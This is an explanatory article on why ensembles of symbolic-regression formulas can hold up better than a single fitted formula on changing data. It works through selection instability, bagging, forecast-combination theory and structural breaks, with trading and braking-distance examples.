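# Why a single fitted formula may fail on new data where an ensemble of formulas holds up

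## Fitted formulas, ensembles and data that change

Symbolic regression searches for an explicit mathematical formula that fits a set of data. In ordinary regression, a person picks the shape of the formula, such as a straight line, and the computer only tunes its constants. Symbolic regression looks for the shape and the constants together, and the result is usually short enough to read. Researchers use it in physics, medicine and finance. The usual output is the single formula that did best on past data. An ensemble keeps several formulas and combines their outputs by averaging, weighting or voting. The choice matters most for non-stationary data, whose statistical behaviour changes over time. A single formula can fail badly on such data, while an ensemble's performance often drops less.

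Martín, Quintana and Isasi (2019), in *Grammatical Evolution-based Ensembles for Algorithmic Trading*, used a computer search to find rules for choosing each day whether to hold the S&P 500 share index or cash. On every trading day of 2015, the search produced a new rule, the one with the best return it could find over the previous three years. An investor who always followed the newest rule would have lost 16.9% that year after trading costs, on average over 30 repetitions. A majority vote among the latest few rules would have lost 9.0%, and a vote that changed position only on a strong majority would have lost 5.1%. Most of the gap between following the newest rule and following the simple majority came from trading costs, because the newest-rule strategy switched in and out of the market more than twice as often. A single rule fitted to 2012–2014 and used unchanged all year would have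 lost only 1.6%. Voting therefore did better than always following the newest rule but worse than keeping one rule all year, so the number of formulas cannot be the whole explanation.

### How a program finds a formula

Most symbolic regression programs use genetic programming, a method that John Koza popularised in 1992. It breeds formulas by repeated selection, recombination and mutation. The program stores each formula as a tree, with operations at the branching points and variables or constants at the tips. *x*² − cos(*x*), an example from *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression* (2022), can take this form:

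```
        −
      /   \
     ×    cos
    / \     |
   x   x    x
```

The computer works from the tips upwards. At *x* = 2 the left branch gives 4, the right branch gives about −0.42, and the subtraction at the top gives 4.42.

The search starts from a population of random trees and gives each one a fitness score. For numerical predictions the score is usually the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between prediction and outcome. For the trading rules it was the return after costs. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes how PySR, a widely used free program, runs this search. PySR draws a small random group from the population and usually picks the fittest member. It then alters a copy of that member and replaces the oldest formula in the population with the result. Occasionally it also simplifies the formulas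 and tunes their constants with a conventional optimiser. By default 40 populations of 1,000 formulas evolve side by side and exchange members.

The two main kinds of alteration are mutation and crossover. Mutation changes one part of a tree at random, so that cos might become sin. Crossover swaps branches between two trees. For example, swapping the cos(*x*) in *x*² − cos(*x*) with the 3*y* in *x* + 3*y* produces *x*² − 3*y* and *x* + cos(*x*). Most offspring are worse than their parents, and selection removes them over many rounds.

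This procedure does not guarantee the best possible formula. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) notes that finding it is an NP-hard problem, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. The same program can therefore select a different formula from the same data if it uses a different random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of random draws. Removing a few observations can also change which formula it selects. This sensitivity is called selection instability.

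Grammatical evolution, which Martín and colleagues used, also breeds its candidates, but each one is a string of integers that a fixed grammar turns into a formula. The grammar for the trading rules has five options wherever a true-or-false expression must go (and, or, not, greater than, less than) and sixteen wherever a number must go (prices and market indicators). The program divides the next integer by the number of options and uses the remainder to pick one, counting from zero. In a worked example from Martín and colleagues, the string begins 15, 161, 179, 174, 202. The 15 only opens the rule. Then 161 leaves remainder 1 on division by 5, which selects "or"; 179 leaves 4, "less than"; 174 leaves 14 on division by 16, the upper trend line; and 202 leaves 10, a recent three-month maximum. The first half of the rule is then "the upper trend line is below the recent maximum, or …", and the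 integers that follow fill in the rest. The grammar rules out nonsense such as comparing a price with a true-or-false value, and it lets the designer build in knowledge of the field, but the search and the choice of winner are as random as before.

A long enough formula can fit the noise in any data set, so accuracy is seldom the only aim. Many programs therefore report an accuracy-complexity front (also called a Pareto front), which is the set of found formulas that no other found formula beats on both accuracy and simplicity. PySR by default measures complexity as the number of nodes in the tree (six for the tree above) and returns the most accurate formula at each size.

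A person or a scoring rule must still pick a formula from the front. PySR's score is the drop in the logarithm of the error per added node. Suppose a formula with 3 nodes has an error of 1.00, one with 5 nodes 0.25, and one with 9 nodes 0.20. The step from 3 to 5 nodes scores ln(4)/2, about 0.69, and the step from 5 to 9 scores ln(1.25)/4, about 0.06, so the five-node formula scores highest, although the nine-node formula is more accurate. *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (2026), a nuclear physics study, selected its published equations from 25 independent PySR runs, mostly by this score but sometimes by accuracy, and rejected equations that blow up to infinity within the range of the data. This procedure is sensible, but it relies on a lot of judgement. The formulas that are not chosen can also behave very differently from the chosen one outside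 the training range, as Fall (2026) found for formulas on a single front in *Data-derived extrapolation priors for post-hoc Pareto reranking in symbolic regression*.

### From one winner to several

The simplest way to build an ensemble is to keep the candidate formulas from repeated runs with different seeds instead of discarding all but one. Another way is to resample the data. In bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, the program draws observations at random from the training data, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original. Some observations appear more than once, and roughly a third do not appear at all. The program repeats this process and fits one formula to each sample.

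Fifty full searches take fifty times as much computation as one, which has discouraged people from running them. Virgolin (2020), in *Genetic Programming is Naturally Suited to Evolve Bagging Ensembles*, avoids most of this computation by calculating each formula's outputs once, on the full training data, and reusing them to score the formula on every bootstrap sample. For a formula of 100 nodes and 50 samples, this reduces the work per observation from about 5,000 steps to about 150. A single evolutionary run then yields the best formula for each sample.

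Members can also come from different periods. A rolling window is a fixed number of the most recent observations that moves forward in time, and each position of the window gives another formula. In the trading experiment, the window held three years of daily prices and moved one day at a time, so neighbouring rules shared all but one day of their training data. Most of the disagreement between them probably came from the randomness of the search, and little of it from new information about the market. Windows years apart would give a more varied ensemble. Another option is to take the members from one accuracy-complexity front, as Pimenta and colleagues did in 2017 for a stock-trading system, so that they differ in complexity by construction.

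The usual ways to combine numerical predictions are the mean and the median. If five formulas predict 10, 11, 12, 13 and 94, the mean is 28 and the median is 12. The median is safer when one formula contains an exponential or a division that can produce extreme values, though it also ignores a single formula that is right when the others are wrong. *Parametric Matrix Models for Emulation in Nuclear and Many-Body Physics* (2026) uses the variance or standard deviation of the predictions to estimate uncertainty. This estimate measures only disagreement, so it can be small even when the formulas are all wrong because they share a fault.

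An ensemble can combine yes-or-no signals by vote, and the details of the vote can decide the outcome. Suppose that of five trading rules, the three oldest signal "index" and the two newest signal "cash". Under a simple majority, the investor holds the index. Martín and colleagues also tried weights of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, from oldest to newest. With these weights, the two newest rules carry 0.55 of the vote, and the investor sells. If a change of position needs four votes out of five, an investor who already holds the index keeps it. Giving recent rules more weight suits a market that has really changed, but otherwise it mostly brings back the instability that the vote was supposed to remove.

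### What it means for data to change

"Conditions changed" can describe different events, which a car's braking distance can illustrate. A common rule of thumb estimates the distance in metres by dividing the speed in km/h by ten and squaring the result, which gives 25 metres at 50 km/h and 100 metres at 100 km/h. Suppose that this rule is exactly right for one car, and that a program has fitted a straight line to data from drives at 30 to 50 km/h. The best line is about 0.8 times the speed minus 15.7, and its error within that range is at most 0.7 metres.

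Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs while the relationship between input and outcome stays the same. Suppose the driver moves from the city to a motorway and now brakes from 100 km/h. The line predicts 64 metres, but the car needs 100, even though the car itself has not changed. The squared formula would still have worked, but the slow drives gave little reason to prefer it to the line. Five straight lines fitted to five resamples of the slow drives would all predict about 64 metres, so an ensemble of them would not help much, though one that included some curved formulas might.

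Concept drift is a change over time in the relationship that a formula describes. As a car's brake pads wear, for example, its stopping distance at 50 km/h rises from 25 metres to 30 over a year. The speeds driven haven't changed, but a formula that was exactly right in January is 5 metres out by December. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring drift. Recurring drift, such as fraud patterns that return every shopping season, makes deleting old formulas a problem, because a formula that is wrong today may be right again in a few months.

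A structural break is an abrupt change, at one date, in the relationship between variables or in the level of a series. For example, a car's owner fits cheaper tyres on 1 January, and the distance the car needs to stop from 50 km/h jumps from 25 metres to 35. A structural break in the relationship is the sudden form of concept drift. Economists and finance researchers tend to use the term "structural break", and machine-learning researchers "concept drift".

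### Testing in time order

The standard way to check a fitted model is to hold out part of the data during fitting and then measure the error on that part. This error is called out-of-sample because the held-out data played no part in fitting or choosing the model. Researchers commonly pick the held-out part at random. Virgolin, for example, trains on 70% of each data set, tests on the other 30%, and repeats the split 40 times. A random split is sound if the order of the observations carries no information, a property statisticians call exchangeability. Reuter and Olivetti de Franca (2026) point out in *Are you sure?*, a survey of uncertainty in symbolic regression, that dependence over time can violate this property.

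If a driver records braking distances at 50 km/h for four years and changes to the new tyres at the start of year four, a random split puts about a quarter new-tyre drives in both the training and test data. The best single prediction is then 27.5 metres, which is 2.5 metres out on old tyres and 7.5 metres out on new ones. The training and test errors match, so the model looks stable. Fitting the model to the first three years and testing it on the fourth gives a prediction of 25 metres, which is 10 metres out on every drive in the test. Only this 10-metre error resembles what the driver would have experienced.

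A random split also hides failures on new inputs. It puts motorway drives in both the training and test sets, so the program fits its formula to data that already includes fast drives, and the formula is never tested beyond the range of the training data. A random test set exposes lucky formulas fairly well when observations are independent. But neighbouring days in a time series resemble each other, so a formula that matches the quirks of one week also scores well on other days from that week in the test set.

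The remedy is to fit on earlier data and test on later data. A backtest does this by running a prediction or trading rule over past data as if in real time. A stricter version tests the model on each observation before using that observation to update it. Design choices also have to be made on the earlier data. Martín and colleagues chose their number of rules and their voting threshold on data up to 2012 and reported results for 2013 to 2017. If they had tuned the threshold on the later years, those years would no longer have been out-of-sample.

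Testing in time order leaves fewer distinct test periods to average over. Thirty repetitions with different seeds measure how much the search varies, but all thirty use the same 2015 data. A method that happens to suit the one break in the test period can therefore look better than it is.

### Three causes of failure

When a formula does worse on later data, there are three explanations to keep apart, and each calls for its own evidence.

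One reason a single fitted formula may fail on new data is that the search made an unlucky choice among formulas that scored almost equally. In *Towards Autonomous Formulaic Alpha Discovery*, a survey of automated searches for stock-ranking formulas, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) write a formula's observed fitness as its true usefulness plus noise. A search that keeps the highest-scoring formula therefore favours formulas whose noise happened to be positive. Among 1,000 worthless formulas with independent, normally distributed noise, the best would be expected to score about 3.2 standard deviations above zero. The failure appears even on new data from the same period and conditions, and searches with different random seeds select formulas that perform differently later.

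A formula can also fail when new inputs fall outside the range of its training data. If it was fitted to town drives, for example, its errors will be concentrated on motorway drives, and it will still work in town. Whether an ensemble helps depends on whether its formulas take different shapes outside the training range.

The remaining cause is a change in the relationship itself. Yu and colleagues represent this by making fitness depend on time, so the best formula in one year need not be the best in the next. Such a change shows up as error on familiar inputs, for example when the same 50 km/h now gives a longer distance. Every formula fitted to the old data is then out of date, however carefully it was chosen, and refitting on newer data is an alternative remedy to averaging.

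In real cases, these problems occur together. A share index can reach record prices in the same months in which investors change how they react to interest rates, and the rule in use may have looked good only by luck when it was chosen. A yearly loss of 16.9% combines all of these effects with trading costs, so we can't tell from that figure alone how much each contributed.

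## Theory: choosing one formula and averaging many when conditions are stable

Conditions are stable when new observations come from the same source as the training data, over the same range of inputs and with the same relationship to the outcome. Even then, a single fitted formula can predict poorly because the search may have picked the wrong one. Statisticians understand this cause of failure best, and most of the theory of averaging concerns it.

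### Selection instability

The statistician Leo Breiman analysed the problem in *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection* (1996), starting with an example of 20 data points that follow *y* = 2*x*² plus noise, with *x* between −1 and 1. The candidates are the best-fitting polynomials of degree 0 to 10. The straight line cannot follow the parabola. The tenth-degree curve fits the 20 points best, but it oscillates between them and predicts new points badly. Someone who knew each curve's true error, or had a test set of a million points, would pick the curve with the lowest true error. An analyst has only estimates of these errors and picks the curve with the lowest estimate. Breiman calls the difference in true error between these two choices the predictive loss.

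Predictive loss is large when the fitting procedure is unstable, meaning a small change in the data can produce very different candidates. Breiman compared several ways of fitting a linear formula with many possible variables. Subset selection keeps a few variables and drops the rest, so changing a single observation can swap one variable for another. Ridge regression keeps every variable and shrinks the coefficients towards zero, so a small change in the data moves the formula only slightly. Symbolic regression is closer to subset selection because it also makes all-or-nothing choices about what a formula contains, and it has far more options to choose from.

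In one simulation, Breiman repeatedly generated 60 observations of 30 variables and chose among the fitted formulas by cross-validation, which fits on part of the data, tests on the rest and rotates the parts. The average predictive loss was 10.5 for subset selection and 3.6 for ridge regression, on a scale of total squared error over 60 new observations, where unpredictable noise accounts for 60. Subset selection's candidates often included a better formula than ridge regression's, but the analyst could not reliably identify it.

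Training error gave little indication of which formula would predict best. Breiman took one of the simulated data sets, left out one observation at a time and fitted a six-variable formula to the rest, which gave 60 formulas. Their true errors varied about ten times as much as their training errors. More variables make the problem worse. In a simplified case that Breiman solved mathematically, the predictive loss of subset selection grows with the cube root of the number of variables, even when the analyst has a test set as large as the training set. The loss of ridge regression stays bounded.

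Instability is worst when many different formulas fit the data almost equally well. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in *Statistical Modeling* (2001), after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Rayegan, Li and Menzies (2026), in *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated*, measured how often it affects the predictions of decision trees in software engineering. They ran the same learner 20 times with different random seeds on 127 problems and checked 12,700 test cases. The 20 runs gave sufficiently similar predictions in 364 cases (about 3%) with the default settings and in 1,740 cases (13.7%) with better settings. The trees remained as varied as before, which shows that models can differ in structure and still give similar predictions. Someone who only wants predictions need only worry about disagreement in the outputs, but the variety of structures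 is itself a problem for someone who wants to read the formula as an explanation.

### Why the winner's score is too good

Choosing the best of many noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose each candidate's estimated error is correct on average. The lowest estimate is never higher than the estimate for the truly best candidate, so on average it is at or below that candidate's true error. The chosen formula's true error cannot be lower than the best candidate's. The winner's estimated error is therefore too low on average whenever luck affects the choice.

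Among the 1,000 worthless formulas mentioned earlier, the winner's lead was entirely luck. If the formulas differ in quality, part of the lead is real. When true quality and noise are both normally distributed and vary by the same amount, half of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real.

In Breiman's simulation, cross-validation that left out ten observations at a time understated the error of the selected formula by 6.5 on average. Leaving out one at a time understated it by 19.2 and led to slightly worse choices, with a predictive loss of 11.6 instead of 10.5. A fresh test set, used once after the choice, would correct the error estimate but would not recover a better formula that the analyst had already rejected.

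### What an average guarantees

An analyst who cannot tell which formula is best can average them instead. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, published an identity that gives the exact effect on squared error. Take a single input. Let *p*ᵢ be the prediction of member *i*, *p̄* the mean of the predictions and *y* the outcome. Each member's error splits into two parts:

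*p*ᵢ − *y* = (*p*ᵢ − *p̄*) + (*p̄* − *y*)

Squaring both sides and averaging over the members gives three terms:

mean of (*p*ᵢ − *y*)² = mean of (*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)² + (*p̄* − *y*)² + 2(*p̄* − *y*) × mean of (*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)

The last term is zero, because deviations from a mean cancel out. Rearranging the rest gives the identity:

(*p̄* − *y*)² = mean of (*p*ᵢ − *y*)² − mean of (*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)²

The squared error of the average equals the members' mean squared error minus their mean squared deviation from the average. The same holds for a weighted average if the weights sum to one and both means use those weights.

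Suppose three formulas predict 8, 10 and 15. Their average is 11, and their spread is (9 + 1 + 16)/3 = 8.67, whatever the outcome.

| True value | Members' squared errors | Their mean | Spread | Average's squared error | Best member's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 16, 4, 9 | 9.67 | 8.67 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 4, 0, 25 | 9.67 | 8.67 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 144, 100, 25 | 89.67 | 8.67 | 81 | 25 |

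If the true value is 12, the average beats all three members. If it is 10, the members' mean error and the average's error are the same as in the first case, but the second formula is exactly right and beats the average. If it is 20, all three predictions are too low and the average is worse than the closest one, as it always is when the members disagree and the true value lies outside their range.

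The identity is arithmetic and holds at every point, wherever the data came from, so it also holds after a covariate shift, a gradual drift or a structural break. But it guarantees only that the average's error is no larger than the members' mean error, which is the expected error of a member picked at random. The average may still have a large error, and it may do worse than the best member or a well-chosen one. The value of the guarantee therefore depends on how well the analyst can choose. When the formulas are nearly equal, choosing by score may be little better than choosing at random, which makes averaging attractive. If one formula is clearly better and the analyst can tell from the data, averaging it with the others can increase the error.

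Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, warn that people have "often erroneously cited" the identity as the reason all ensembles work. In this form it applies only to squared error and the arithmetic mean, not to the median or a majority vote. A majority vote can even do worse than its members. If three trading rules make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 65% of the time when each rule is right 60% of the time, but only about 35% of the time when each is right 40% of the time.

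More disagreement among the members also does not necessarily make their average more accurate. If the predictions 8, 10 and 15 are replaced with 3, 10 and 20, the average is still 11, so with a true value of 12 its squared error is still 1. The spread grows from 8.67 to 48.67, but the members' mean squared error grows by the same amount. Wood and colleagues therefore argue against maximising diversity and treat it as a trade-off with the members' accuracy.

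Krogh and Vedelsby ran into this trade-off when they trained five neural networks on 200 examples of a square wave, holding back a different set from each network. Holding back more examples should make the networks disagree more, but it also leaves each one with less to learn from. The ensemble's error was the same with 40 examples held back as with none, and in other set-ups holding examples back sometimes lowered the error and sometimes raised it. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies the identity to AI systems that forecast yes-or-no questions, and measures each system's value by how much worse the best available team becomes without it. By that measure, a mediocre forecaster with unusual errors can be worth more than a good one that duplicates the rest.

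### Correlated errors and shared faults

The identity describes one prediction at a time. The usual gain from averaging over many predictions depends on how strongly the members' errors are correlated. Suppose that *M* formulas are equally good and have no systematic bias, that each has error variance σ², and that the errors of any two have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is the sum of *M* variances and *M*(*M* − 1) covariances, divided by *M*²:

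[*M*σ² + *M*(*M* − 1)*r*σ²] / *M*² = σ² × [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*M*]

The factor in the last bracket is the share of a single formula's error variance that remains after averaging.

| Error correlation *r* | 5 formulas | 20 formulas | No limit on number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.525 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.905 | 0.90 |

If the formulas' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five formulas removes 40% of the error variance, and adding more can raise that to at most 50%. With a correlation of 0.9, averaging five removes 8%, which reduces the typical error in the original units by only about 4%. After the first few formulas, finding ones with different errors usually helps more than adding more of the same kind. Repeated searches on one data set are all affected by the same chance patterns in the data, which limits how different their errors can be.

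Some of the correlation between the formulas' errors is unavoidable, because unpredictable noise in the outcome affects every formula equally. Suppose this noise has a variance of 9, and each formula adds an independent error with a variance of 1. Each formula's total error variance is then 10, and the correlation between any two formulas' errors is 0.9. Averaging five formulas cuts the total only to 9.2, but this removes four fifths of the variance that the choice of formula could influence. In data that are mostly noise, such as daily share returns, even a very successful ensemble can therefore look only slightly better than its members.

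Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the formulas share. If every formula is off by *b* on average, the expected squared error of the ensemble is *b*² plus the variance above. The straight lines fitted earlier to braking distances in town predict about 64 metres at 100 km/h, when the car needs 100. If lines from different resamples scatter independently around 64 with a standard deviation of 2 metres, the expected squared error of one line is 36² + 4 = 1,300. Averaging five lines reduces it to 1,296.8, and no number of lines can bring it below 1,296. A shared bias can also arise in familiar conditions. For example, if the outcome has a seasonal cycle and the search cannot build one into a formula, all the formulas will miss it.

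### Bagging

Bagging, the resampling method described earlier, is meant to produce fits with different errors from a single data set. Breiman introduced it in *Bagging Predictors* (1996). He argued that if an analyst could collect many independent training sets, fit a formula to each and average the results, the average would have a lower expected squared error than a single fit, unless all the fits were identical. This follows from the same arithmetic as the identity above. But the analyst has only one training set, so bagging uses bootstrap samples to imitate independent ones.

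Breiman tested bagging on regression trees, which predict a number from a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. With 25 bootstrap samples, the mean squared error fell by 21% to 46% across five data sets. It fell from 20.0 to 11.6 for Boston house prices and from 23.9 to 18.8 for ozone levels. The test observations always came from the same source as the training data, so these results measure how well bagging protects against an unlucky fit, not against changed conditions.

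When a procedure is stable, it gives nearly the same formula on every sample, so averaging gains little, and fitting to resampled data instead of the real data can make predictions slightly worse. Breiman showed this with linear formulas of different sizes. Bagging helped the small formulas when the outcome depended on many weak variables, because the choice of variables was unstable. It gave no improvement when only three strong variables mattered and subset selection was already nearly optimal. It made predictions worse when the formulas used all or nearly all 30 variables, since there was little left to choose. Virgolin classes formulas from genetic programming as low-bias and high-variance, meaning they are roughly right on average but vary a lot from one training set to the next. They should therefore be good candidates for bagging.

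Resampling is only one way to disturb the data. In his work on instability, Breiman left out ten observations at a time, refitted 30 times and averaged the results, which lowered the predictive loss of subset selection from 10.5 to 7.1. Doubling the number of refits lowered it only to 6.7. Adding random noise to the outcomes and averaging 50 refits lowered it to 4.9. But ridge regression, at 3.6, and two other shrinkage methods, at 4.3 and 3.1, did better still without averaging. A stable way of fitting one formula can thus remove the need for an ensemble. Breiman argued that nonlinear methods usually have no simple and effective stable alternative, which seems true of symbolic regression too.

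Averaging also loses the main attraction of symbolic regression, a readable formula. Breiman noted that an average of six-variable formulas generally contains many more than six variables. An average of 50 evolved formulas is still an explicit formula, but hardly anyone could read it.

### Bayesian model averaging

Bagging gives every member the same weight. Bayesian model averaging instead weights each model by the probability that it is the true one, given the data. For two models the prediction is

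P(model 1) × prediction of model 1 + P(model 2) × prediction of model 2

with both probabilities updated from the data by Bayes' rule. Agapitos, O'Neill and Brabazon (2014), in *Ensemble Bayesian Model Averaging in Genetic Programming*, applied this to evolved formulas. They argue that analysts typically select one program from the population and then proceed as if it had generated the data. This ignores the uncertainty about the choice, so the stated confidence is too high and the program generalises poorly. Their method keeps all the programs in the population and weights them by skill on the training data. The members can be single programs or whole ensembles. On a number of artificial symbolic regression problems, it generalised better than standard ways of selecting one model and better than other ways of building ensembles in genetic programming.

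In practice, Bayesian averaging can put almost all the weight on one model. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (Zou, Vasnev and colleagues, 2025) sets out a common approximation in which a model's weight is proportional to its error variance raised to the power −*n*/2, where *n* is the number of observations, with a further penalty for each parameter. If two formulas have the same number of parameters and one has a 2% higher error variance on the training data, then with 100 observations the better formula gets 1.02⁵⁰, or about 2.7, times the weight of the other. With 1,000 observations it gets 1.02⁵⁰⁰, or about 20,000, times the weight, so the ensemble is in effect a single formula.

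This is reasonable if one of the candidates is the true model, because a thousand observations are then strong evidence about which one it is. If every candidate is only an approximation, the weights still concentrate on whichever fits best, even though a mixture might predict better. With evolved formulas, a 2% lead may also be mostly luck, because the search has already selected them for their training scores. A gentler rule makes each weight proportional to one divided by the model's error, so the same 2% lead gives weights of about 0.505 and 0.495.

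### The forecast combination puzzle

If the members differ in quality, equal weights are usually not the best possible ones. The optimal weights minimise the mean squared error of the combination, and they follow from the members' error variances and correlations. Yet in practice the simple average often does as well as weights that analysts estimate from past errors, or better. Robert Clemen drew attention to this in a 1989 review, and James Stock and Mark Watson named it the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, as Chan and Pauwels (2015) recount in *Is it optimal to combine forecast with a simple average?*

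The main explanation is that the optimal weights are unknown and estimating them introduces new errors. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, also reports a finding by Claeskens and colleagues that sample-to-sample variation in the estimated weights can bias a combination even when each of its members is unbiased, and can also raise its variance.

Optimal weights may improve only slightly on equal weights. If two unbiased forecasts have uncorrelated errors with variances of 1.0 and 1.2, the optimal weights are about 0.545 and 0.455, and they give a combined variance of 0.545. Equal weights give 0.550, less than 1% more. If the estimated weight on the first forecast misses its optimal value by *d*, the combined variance rises by 2.2*d*², so estimating the weights helps only if the typical miss is below about 0.045. With normally distributed errors, that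 takes roughly 120 past forecasts, or 30 years of quarterly data. If the error variances are 1 and 4 instead, the optimal weights give 0.80 and equal weights give 1.25, which is worse than the variance of 1 from using the better forecast alone. Twenty past forecasts are then enough for estimated weights to do much better than equal weights.

The puzzle is thus strongest among near-equal members, which repeated searches on one data set tend to produce. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, distinguish between combining forecasts to do as well as the best member without knowing which one it is and combining them to do better than every member. A weighting method designed for one aim can fail at the other. They propose treating the simple average as one more candidate in a scheme that learns weights, which in their tests avoided most of the error added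 by estimating the weights.

Part of the puzzle comes from how researchers compare methods. Chan and Pauwels simulated a series from a known formula and compared that formula's forecasts with the average of two cruder forecasts. When the test period had five observations, the average appeared to beat the true formula more than 40% of the time, but fewer than 4% of the comparisons were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) find in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* that the usual way of producing combinations leaves statistical tests with little power to distinguish one set of weights from another, which favours the simple average. More efficient estimation avoids this problem where it is feasible.

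*The Simulacrum* (2026) describes a neural network that learned to combine two types of forecast. The combination was more accurate than either type alone on almost all the data sets in a large public archive, but it beat a simple average of the two in only about 49–59% of cases, depending on the data set. Most of the benefit came from combining the forecasts rather than from the choice of weights.

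Zou and colleagues also describe what happens between equal and freely estimated weights, when an analyst requires the weights to sum to one, to lie between zero and one, or both. Tighter restrictions generally reduce the variance of the combined forecast, because the estimated weights are less able to fit noise, but they can increase its bias, because the best weights may lie outside the permitted range. Equal weights are the tightest restriction and have no estimation error, because nothing is estimated.

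In their simulations, which used 10,000 observations, free weights generally gave the lowest error on new data, except when the inputs often took extreme values and the candidate models also shared many of the same variables. In one such case, free weights had about one sixth of the training error of weights that had to be non-negative and sum to one, but a higher error on new data. Evolved formulas often share variables and sub-expressions, and few analysts have 10,000 observations, so tight restrictions or equal weights look like a safer starting point for combining these formulas.

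Zou and colleagues suggest choosing among the restrictions by splitting the data at random into three parts. The analyst fits the models on the first part, estimates the weights on the second and uses the third to see which restriction gives the narrowest range of prediction errors. The random split suits the stable conditions assumed here. For data that change over time, the third part would have to come after the other two.

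## Theory: what combining does when the relationship changes

When the relationship between inputs and outcome changes, including data from before the change biases a fitted formula towards the old relationship. Excluding those data leaves fewer observations to fit, which increases variance. An ensemble can combine formulas fitted to all the data with formulas fitted only to data from after the change. Whether it should depends on the size of the change and how well the analyst can date it.

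### Choosing how far back to look

The simplest formula is a constant. Suppose a series varies around a mean with a noise variance of 4, and the mean rose by 1 ten periods ago. An analyst estimates the current mean by averaging the last 10, 20 or 40 observations. The 10-observation estimate has no bias and a variance of 4/10, so its expected squared error is 0.40. Half of the last 20 observations come from before the jump, so that estimate is 0.5 too low on average, and its expected squared error is 0.5² + 4/20 = 0.45. The 40-observation estimate is 0.75 too low on average and has a variance of 0.10, so its expected squared error is 0.66.

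The plain average of the three estimates has a bias of (0 + 0.5 + 0.75)/3, or 0.42. The windows overlap, so their errors are correlated, and the variance of the average is 0.17. Its mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance, is 0.34, lower than that of any of the three windows alone.

| Estimate | Squared error, no jump | Jump of 1 | Jump of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 10 periods | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
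| Last 20 periods | 0.20 | 0.45 | 4.20 |
| Last 40 periods | 0.10 | 0.66 | 9.10 |
| Average of the three | 0.17 | 0.34 | 2.94 |

The average does well after the small jump because it gives older data gradually less weight. Each of the last ten observations gets 5.8% of the weight, each of the ten before them 2.5%, and each of the oldest twenty 0.8%. A single window has to drop all data before one date. The best single window for a jump of 1 is 13 periods long, and its error is still 0.36.

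With a jump of 4, the average is about seven times as bad as the last ten periods alone. The average beats all three windows only when the jump is between about 0.4 and 1.2. The longest window is best for smaller jumps, and the shortest is best for larger ones. But an analyst would have to know that the break came ten periods ago to choose the last ten periods on purpose. A jump of 4 is twice the standard deviation of the noise, so it would be obvious on a chart within a few periods. Averaging over windows therefore helps when breaks are modest or their dates are unknown, and it hurts when a large break is visible.

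Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, derived the same trade-off for regressions. They showed that the standard solution of using only post-break data need not give the best forecasts. The best share of pre-break data is larger when the break is small, when few observations have followed it, and when the noise increased at the break, because the older data are then less noisy. They suggest choosing a single window by its recent forecasting record if the break is large and well defined, and combining forecasts from different windows if it is small.

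Some breaks are small enough to ignore. In the example, the last 40 periods and the last 10 have equal errors when the jump is about 0.73, so an analyst choosing between these two should use the last 40 if the jump is smaller. Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, built a statistical test around this break-even point. Standard tests check for a break of any size, while theirs checks for one large enough that post-break data forecast better than the full sample. If the break date is known, this raises the threshold for the test statistic from 3.84 to 7.00 at the usual 5% level. In a large collection of macroeconomic and financial series, they found that breaks that matter for forecasting were two to three times rarer than a standard test indicated.

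### Averaging over windows

Pesaran and Pick (2011), in *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows*, analysed the average of forecasts from many estimation windows, all ending at the present. After a break in the mean, this average has a smaller bias than the forecast from the longest window, provided that window reaches back beyond the break. Its total error is also lower for all but the smallest breaks. But a window that starts exactly at the break has no bias, and Pesaran and Pick also show that if this window contains plenty of observations, it gives the lowest error and averaging cannot improve on it.

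In their exact calculations for 100 observations with a break ten periods ago, whether averaging helps depends on the alternative. They average over all windows from 10 to 100 periods. If the mean has jumped by one standard deviation of the noise, the average's squared error, in units of the noise variance, is 0.255 lower than that of the 100-period window but 0.465 higher than that of the last ten periods. Using only the last ten periods is already slightly better than averaging when the jump is 0.4 standard deviations.

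That comparison assumes a known break date. Pesaran and Pick also ran simulations in which a standard procedure estimated the date. Forecasts that used only data after the estimated break were worse than the average forecast for jumps of up to 0.75 standard deviations, and better only for a jump of a full standard deviation. So averaging is better for a wider range of breaks when the date is uncertain.

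They then tested the methods on weekly returns of futures on 20 share indices, with data up to November 2008. The average combined forecasts from ten estimation windows of 15 to 156 weeks. Its typical error was 3.2% lower than that of forecasts based on data since the last estimated break, a statistically significant difference for 8 of the 20 indices. It was also significantly more accurate than a single 15-week window for half of the indices. But its error was only 0.4% lower than that of a single 156-week window and 0.05% lower than that of an 85-week window, and neither difference was significant for any index. No other method was significantly better than the average for any index. In data this noisy, averaging mainly protects against using too few observations.

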